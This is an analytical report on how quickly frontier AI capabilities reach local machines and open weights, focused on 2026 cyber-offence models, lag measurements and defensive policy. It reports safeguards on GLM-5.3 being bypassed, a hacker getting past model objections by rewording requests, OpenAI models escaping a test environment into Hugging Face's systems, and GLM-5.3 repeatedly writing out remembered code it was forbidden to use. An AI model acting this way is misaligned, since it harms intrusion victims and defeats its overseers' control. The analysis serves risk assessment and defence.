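Only that summer, Osman, who runs a company that supports local AI, had predicted that "GLM 5.2 class intelligence" would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. He called this conservative. He relied on a study of 51 open models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which found that the number of weights needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months. For a drop from 753 billion weights to 27 billion, that gives

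3.5 × log₂(753 / 27) = 3.5 × 4.8 = about 17 months

Measured by the August index, it took two months. The forecast was wrong partly because it was based on GLM-5.2's size rather than on what small models could already do. On version 4.0 of the index, Alibaba's previous 27-billion-weight model, Qwen3.6, had scored 46 in April, while GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, had 51, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). So before Osman spoke, most of the 28-fold difference in size already accounted for only a few points on these tests.

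### Tokens, facts and long tasks

Qwen3.8-27B reaches its score by generating a large number of tokens. Tunguz reports that it used 160 million on the August index, against a median of 43 million for its class. On version 5 it used 128 million, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 54 million for that closed model at its highest setting. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B's version 5 score drops from 20 to 10.

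Those extra tokens take longer on slower machines. Artificial Analysis reports that the hosted model writes 64 tokens per second and needs 28.8 minutes for an average index task, so a task takes about

28.8 × 60 × 64 = 110,000 tokens

Mori Shige's DGX Spark ran the previous Qwen model of this size at 12.1 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 110,000 tokens takes two and a half hours. Speculative decoding raised the speed to 29.4 tokens per second, which cuts the time to one hour. An RTX 5090 running at half its theoretical maximum speed would take about 28 minutes, the same as the hosted service.

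On short tasks, a local model takes a few seconds longer than a cloud model. Tunguz gave 25 of his work tasks, such as summarising articles, to Qwen3.8-27B on his own machine and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. Both averaged 8 points out of 9, but the local model took 7.2 seconds per task and the cloud model took 1.1. The tasks may have been too easy to separate the models, and another DeepSeek model marked the answers.

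Small models recall fewer facts because they have fewer weights to store them in. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Qwen3.8-27B answered 17.3% of the questions correctly. The test makes up only 15% of version 5 of the index, including the part that rewards models for not guessing (Raschka, 2026). The previous generation had the same weakness. According to the written version of Osman's talk, Qwen3.6-27B beat a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on some coding tests but lost to it in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

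The biggest drop came on newer agent tests. Qwen3.8-27B solved 79.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6% of Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 0.5% of a related test on scientific research. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the measured one. The drop is consistent with that warning but doesn't prove tuning, because a harder test lowers every model's score. Comparing Qwen3.8-27B with GLM-5.2 again on version 5 would be the best check, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* gives no version 5 score for the larger model.

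Still, the small model looks much further from the frontier on the new tests. In August it was 11 points behind Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. On version 5 it is 37 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57. Part of the wider gap comes from the change of tests and part from real progress at the frontier, since GPT-6 Astra is newer than Opus 5.

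(Mozilla's September figure of 23 points between the overall leader and the best model on one graphics processor seems to leave out Qwen3.8-27B. With it, the gap on that version of the index was 11.)

### The local lag at the end of 2026

Qwen3.8-27B's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score 52 or more on the August scale. GPT-5.5 scored 55 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which is certainly high enough. It came out on 23 April, so the lag was at least 3.7 months. The first closed model to match GLM-5.2's original score of 51 came out in early March. If that model also reached 52 after the August regrading, the lag was 5.3 months.

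The next clear advance on one card came 112 days later, on 4 December, when Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B. Adding half that wait to the lag at release, as with the open-weight lag, gives an average lag of about 5.5 to 7 months. Epoch AI's 2025 average on this index was 6.3 months, so this comparison shows no sign that the local lag has shrunk much.

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on version 5 of the index, five points more than Qwen3.8-27B, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). No other model with fewer than 150 billion weights scored as high, and the trillion-weight Mistral Large 4 was only a point ahead. It is hard to tell when closed models first reached 25 without version 5 scores for older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 even at its lowest setting when it came out on 3 September, so Qwen4-35B-A3B is at least three months behind closed models, and probably much more.

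Whether the new model fits on one card depends on which weights must be in the card's memory. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 57 billion weights. Faisal (2026) explains in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that about 20.5 billion of these belong to n-gram embeddings, tables of numbers for short runs of tokens. At Epoch AI's 4-bit rate, all 57 billion would take about 31 GB and leave almost no room for the cache on a 32 GB card. According to 智东西's headline, the model runs in 18 GB. That is about the size of the main 35 billion weights at 4 bits, so the tables would presumably have to stay in slower memory.

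The lag is longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* reports a score of 144 for the hosted version of a 35-billion-weight model from February 2026. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have passed 144 about five months before GPT-5, or roughly a year before the Qwen model. The lag may have been shorter for the best one-card model of February 2026, because the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for the 35-billion-weight model.

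| Model | Machine | Measure | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 | One card | Artificial Analysis, 2025 version | 5.9 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, February 2026 | One card | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 12 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | 128 GB laptop | Artificial Analysis 4.0 | At least 5 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | One card | Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | 3.7–5.3 months |
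| Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | One card, with some weights in ordinary memory | Artificial Analysis 5.0 | At least 3 months |

Six months to a year is a reasonable estimate of how long frontier performance on established benchmarks takes to reach one consumer machine. The lag is probably greater for long agent tasks and factual knowledge, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Phones

A model with 4 billion weights takes about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which a recent phone can hold. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 at 27 on its index and the 2-billion-weight version at 16, when frontier models scored in the fifties. Each used more than 230 million tokens on the index, more than frontier models did. Using so many tokens is poorly suited to a slow, battery-powered device.

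Osman told his audience that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, but he didn't name the model or cite a test. Epoch AI's data partly support him. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o had scored 49% in May 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 74%. The lag for a phone-sized model was about 11 months on hard science questions and at least 17 months on broad knowledge.

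Phones can already run models that are useful for narrow jobs. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model is stored on the phone, so it works without a signal.

### How many people run models at home

Nobody knows how many people run AI models on their own computers, because a model can run there without sending usage data to anyone. The available figures measure related quantities.

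Downloads are the most direct evidence that people obtain the weights, but they don't measure how many people use them, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times and one person may use a single copy for years. Most downloads on Hugging Face are also of models far too small to resemble a frontier chatbot.

Surveys show that many developers use open models, but not where those models run. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The most common difficulty, which 27% named, was the cost of infrastructure or computing.

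The clearest usage data cover models that run on companies' servers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter's customers choose a model for each request, so they are a poor sample of the public, most of whom use a chatbot's own website or app.

Even models that can run on a home machine are widely sold as hosted services. Artificial Analysis lists ten companies that sell access to Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba charges $3 per million output tokens, so someone who needs a million tokens a month would save very little by buying an RTX 5090 for about $6,000. Buying the card makes more sense for heavy use, because agents reread long inputs and the customer pays for those too. An average index task costs $3.53 at Alibaba's prices, so about 1,700 tasks cost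 as much as the card.

Cost alone therefore gives most people little reason to run a model at home. Those who do probably include many hobbyists, people with private data, people who run agents all day and people who want to avoid a company's rules.

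## Cyber capability in 2026, from restricted access to public weights

Some people who want to avoid a company's rules are criminals who want help breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills.

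Security researchers distinguish between finding a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use, and writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw, for example to read private files or take over the machine. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

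### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with guardrails |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 and publishes its weights later that month |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
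| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that maintain important software. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the programme grew to roughly 200 members, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws before that happened.

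A scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, according to Anthropic figures cited by the policy organisation Aspen Digital. By 22 May, the scan had turned up 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, and reviewers had confirmed 1,587 serious ones. Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

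GLM-5.2 arrived while most security teams still had no access to Mythos. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warned that attackers could now run long, automated jobs where no company would see them. He expected a black market in hosted open-weight models to follow, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it in controlled settings (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, although Z.ai's own description, quoted in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster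 than expected.

Two weeks could do little for safety after release. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, since anyone running a copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular, an independent tester, saw no refusals in 13 simulated attacks.

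The licence is no obstacle to attackers either. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model. Hardware is more of a barrier. According to Cornelißen, the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, but an attacker can rent a server.

### How far behind on cyber tasks

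In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suited to a technically minded beginner, 25 to someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 to someone with three to ten years, and eight to an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

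The second kind of test used simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

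AISI's headline lag is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That figure slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months.

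The open-weight models were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, the costs were:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek-V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same, for the other pair | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: $0.28 |

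AISI gave all models the same number of tokens. But a user could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 45 times on a narrow task for the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5, and the extra attempts would make up for some of the difference in skill.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real, well-defended ones because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. A stall doesn't show whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long job.

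AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An expert might get a good deal more from them with a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working through a long task. Aspen Digital describes how the researcher Niels Provos used a better harness to reproduce some of Mythos's findings with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A start-up called Aisle says it has matched or beaten Mythos on some open-source projects with widely available and open models, though this is a claim about its own product.

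The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber skills and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. By CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by about four months on cyber tasks and six months in general.

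AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated most of it within ten weeks of GLM-5.2's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index restricted to cyber tests. GPT-5.4, released in March, had scored 157, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

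Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on the same index, counting back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for eight weeks. The lag when the weights were published on 28 August was 127 days, or 4.2 months, counting from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April, and 143 days, or 4.7 months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview. So the cyber lag at release did not grow between June and August. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart point out, and the closed models' scores had risen to 171 by October.

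### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai's announcement compared GLM-5.3 with Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 but sends risky security questions to a safer model. All of these scores come from Z.ai:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 | Higher than GLM-5.3 | Higher than GLM-5.3 |

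In these tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was still behind at exploiting them. If Fable 5's guardrails were active during the tests, they may have lowered its scores, and the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 would then be larger.

The finding score deserves some suspicion. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that four days after the announcement, the score was not on the public CyberGym leaderboard, where Z.ai had entered earlier models. Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on how much information the model gets. With GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 3.45% with the least information to 17.12% with the most.

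Memory can inflate such scores as well. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't work for undiscovered flaws in real software, which have no clean original for comparison. When Irregular forbade the model to write out remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models rely on memory too, so the ranking may be roughly right even if every model's score is too high. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, which, if true, would be better evidence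 than any benchmark.

Outside testers have measured how well models exploit flaws, the ability that worried Anthropic in April. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the official fix, and scores points for how much control its exploit achieves. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

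A few weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3, all of it from partial successes. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best closed models. However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so a small, badly defended company would have some reason to worry about it.

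GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 would put it well ahead of K3 and only three points below Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported that score itself, so comparing it with CAISI's scores is risky, but Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was within three points of CAISI's. Outside testing broadly supports the result. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a similar finding by Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

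Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed only three of them at least once, but this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was therefore behind the closed models of August and close to the one that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

### Fixes that users don't have yet

Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in their public code before the update reaches every user. In the meantime, anyone can study the fix to learn about the flaw. ExploitBench measures a model's ability to build an exploit from a flawed version and its fix, so GLM-5.3's improvement there matters most for flaws whose fixes are public but not yet installed.

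Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study this period, known as the patch gap. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes one result, in which the researchers made a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who simply visited it. Lambert takes this as an example of how several things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt, since an attacker still has to get people to the site. That is a fair point about the number of victims, but criminals have long experience of luring people to websites.

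Defenders are losing time at this stage. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers now start using a vulnerability, on average, less than a day after its disclosure. The median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, more than three times the current median. In that time, an organisation working at the median speed could have installed every fix available in April, but it couldn't have patched flaws the maintainers hadn't repaired.

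### The October disclosures

So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October that people began to speak of "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and others in the programming platform GitLab. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. He thinks this looks like the system working, with more people and money going into repairs.

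A disclosure is a warning that a flaw exists, and often a defender found it first. Disclosures can therefore rise without a rise in successful attacks, though attackers can also use each one to learn where to look. The disclosures came about eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but stronger closed models were also in wide use by then, and Lambert does not attribute the wave to any one model. He also mentions the huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month, but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because of its long history of break-ins.

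### Which attacks used open-weight models

The best-documented attacks of 2026 involved closed models:

| Incident | AI involved |
|---|---|
| One hacker breaks into at least 14 companies, reported in June | Closed (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) |
| Misuse that Anthropic stopped, December 2025 to August 2026 | Closed (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Closed (OpenAI models that were still under test) |
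| Unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's tests, from April | Closed (Claude) |
| First known ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent, reported in July | Aspen Digital names no model |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | "Open-source AI agents", model unclear |

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes the first case. Investigators recovered the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa, who had edited his CV on the server he attacked from. His instructions were vague, and the models filled in what he didn't know. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times. The man got around every objection by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish criminal work from legitimate security testing without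 knowing who is asking. He also thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, but he doesn't cite a test of that.

The attack on Taiwan is the closest the table comes to an example of harm from an open-weight model. Axios, reporting findings from researchers at Dream, says only that the agents were open source. An open-source agent can call a closed model, so it is uncertain whether the attack used an open-weight one.

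This record can't show that open-weight models do little harm, because Anthropic and OpenAI can read their customers' sessions but nobody can monitor a downloaded model that way. The attackers most careful to avoid monitoring are also the most likely to use one. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which suggests that strong guardrails or restricted access can keep some attackers away, at least from the company's own products.

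Ordinary computer crime may not need the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that attackers working faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack are a greater danger than new exploits. If so, the open-weight lag at the frontier is a poor guide to most computer crime, because open-weight models passed the level of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 months ago. The lag matters more for attacks on well-maintained software that is hard to break.

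### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The Hugging Face break-in is also the best example of open weights helping a defender. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's staff then asked leading closed models to help analyse the evidence, but safety filters blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, on their own servers.

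Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is also not a typical victim, since it has AI engineers and servers big enough to run GLM-5.2, which few hospitals could find during an attack.

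The case also supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would answer questions about an attack, and a closed developer could have supplied one by approving security teams in advance. Such an arrangement didn't exist or didn't work in July, so Hugging Face relied on public weights. Unlike an approved account, these also let it keep sensitive evidence on its own machines and use the model without the risk of a supplier cutting off access.

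### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In early October Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought existing trends would accelerate rather than danger suddenly leap. His evidence was that the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been public for over a month and he could see little change.

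He was responding to strong warnings. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* listed banks, airports and hospitals among the systems that AI-discovered flaws could put at risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Lambert finds that prediction more reasonable, although so far he has seen chaos only among companies that run large digital products.

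By 30 October, after the disclosures and the first news of the Binance theft, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He says he isn't a security expert, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He still thought people would muddle through and that open-weight models help to balance attack and defence.

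Lambert is probably right that the most frightening predictions have not come true. He treats them as a test that the people who warned about open weights are on course to fail, but the passages he quotes include no date and no threshold for how much damage would confirm a prediction.

His argument about April has a bigger weakness. GLM-5.3 came out after Glasswing's members had spent more than four months using Mythos to look for flaws, so the calm that followed shows what happened when defenders had a head start, which an accidental release in April would not have given them. The head start may have been worth less than Anthropic hoped, since maintainers had fixed only 75 of the reported open-source flaws by late May. But many of Glasswing's members were repairing their own products, and no comparable count of those fixes has appeared.

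GLM-5.3 is also slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, scoring five points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. Two months is a short time to judge a release. The Internet Watch Foundation first saw AI-generated abuse images about eight months after Stable Diffusion came out.

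## What developers can do before and during the delay

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai still published a similar model. Such restrictions can nevertheless give defenders time, and developers that publish weights can make them somewhat harder to misuse.

### What a delay is good for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when it becomes clear what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

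Toner separates rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed level of skill. Training the most advanced models takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government can keep track of the few organisations that own one. But a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year, so anyone trying to contain it has to watch more and more people and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck, since anyone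 can copy the file.

Toner values the current pattern, in which new frontier models stay private and open equivalents arrive months or years later, and she doesn't want developers to publish everything at once. But she objects to plans that depend on keeping a capability out of reach indefinitely. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

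The buffer helps only if defenders get the new capability, or at least its results, before attackers do. They also have to know which attacks to expect and finish their work before the weights come out. A simple sum shows how much depends on the length of the work:

months of exposure = start of the work + length of the work − lag

The start counts in months from the closed model's release, so it is negative for work that begins earlier. With a lag of six months:

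| Defenders start | Work takes 3 months | Work takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the closed release | Done 3 months early | 6 months of exposure |
| 3 months after it | Done just in time | 9 months of exposure |
| 6 months before it | Done 9 months early | Done just in time |

Starting early requires forecasting what the next models will be able to do. Better forecasting is one of Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer, and the other is to delay wide release. For attackers who can rent a server, the date of wide release depends on the open-weight lag, so the longer local lag gives no extra protection.

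Defensive work helps even if it isn't finished when the lag ends. Suppose defenders repair systems at a steady pace over twelve months. If the weights came out on the first day, the average system would stay vulnerable for six months. With a six-month lag, half the systems are safe when the weights appear and the other half stay vulnerable for three months on average, so the average across all systems is 1.5 months. A head start half as long as the job therefore removes three quarters of the exposure. Repairing the most important systems first would help even more. But if a new capability arrives every six months and each takes a year to deal with, the work piles up, and Toner herself is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive at once.

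AISI describes its measured cyber lag of four to seven months as preparation time for defenders. Figures from Project Glasswing suggest this is too short for open-source software. In the 45 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, maintainers fixed 75 of about 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At that pace, the reported flaws alone would take more than ten months to fix, over twice as long as GLM-5.3's weights took to appear. This rough estimate is probably too high, since many of the reports must have been only days or weeks old. Aspen Digital adds that handing out models without people trained to judge their output would deliver "noise without signal".

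### Preparing for a capability that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do with the delay. It traces harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the other three.

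A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff names and contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage if files are stolen, for instance by keeping some false documents on its servers so that the thief can't tell which are real.

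These measures take anywhere from an afternoon to years. Bernardi and colleagues also list backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Both are slow to set up, but they work no matter how the attacker got in, so they depend less on an accurate forecast than software repairs do.

Most biological defences take a long time to put in place. Toner, who says she is no expert, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely and developing vaccines that work against many strains. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, this work should have started well before models could give that help, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than a six-month lag.

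### Access without the weights

The main way to control a model after launch is structured access, which Shevlane (2022) named in *Structured Access*. It means letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. The developer can then set rules for its use, watch whether customers follow them, and change them later. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, allowing some uses (such as picking keywords out of a text), banning others (such as spam), and judging sensitive ones case by case.

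Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor way to prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output, so they released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with it or find replacement code online and use all of it, so Microsoft could not have allowed only the good uses by changing how much it published.

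*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses a newer way of sharing only part of a model, in which some layers stay on the developer's server. The two parts have to exchange data while the model runs, which slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Encryption can let a model run without revealing its weights, but this is practical only up to tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

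Early access for defenders is a form of structured access based on who the user is. Glasswing worked this way. Z.ai did the same when it let only security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks. OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in stages over time.

One objection to restricting access is that it gives a few companies a lot of power. A firm that sells access also decides who gets it, and organisations that Anthropic didn't invite to Glasswing had to wait. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a shared platform could host models from many developers under common standards. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume. Each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it, and the gains may go mostly to people who are already powerful. Surveillance software, for example, helps employers more than employees,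 who can't install it on the boss's computer.

The surveillance example is good, but it doesn't cover every case. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used an open-weight model for help that closed models had refused to give.

### What developers can build into open weights

Trained refusals come with a model's weights, but users can remove them, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens them. Some models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

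A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage.
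2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to discard.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers also tried the word list alone, which discarded 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. They tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but their general knowledge didn't suffer.

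The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it meets a forbidden subject:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the removed subject | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way far sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Gave way quickly |
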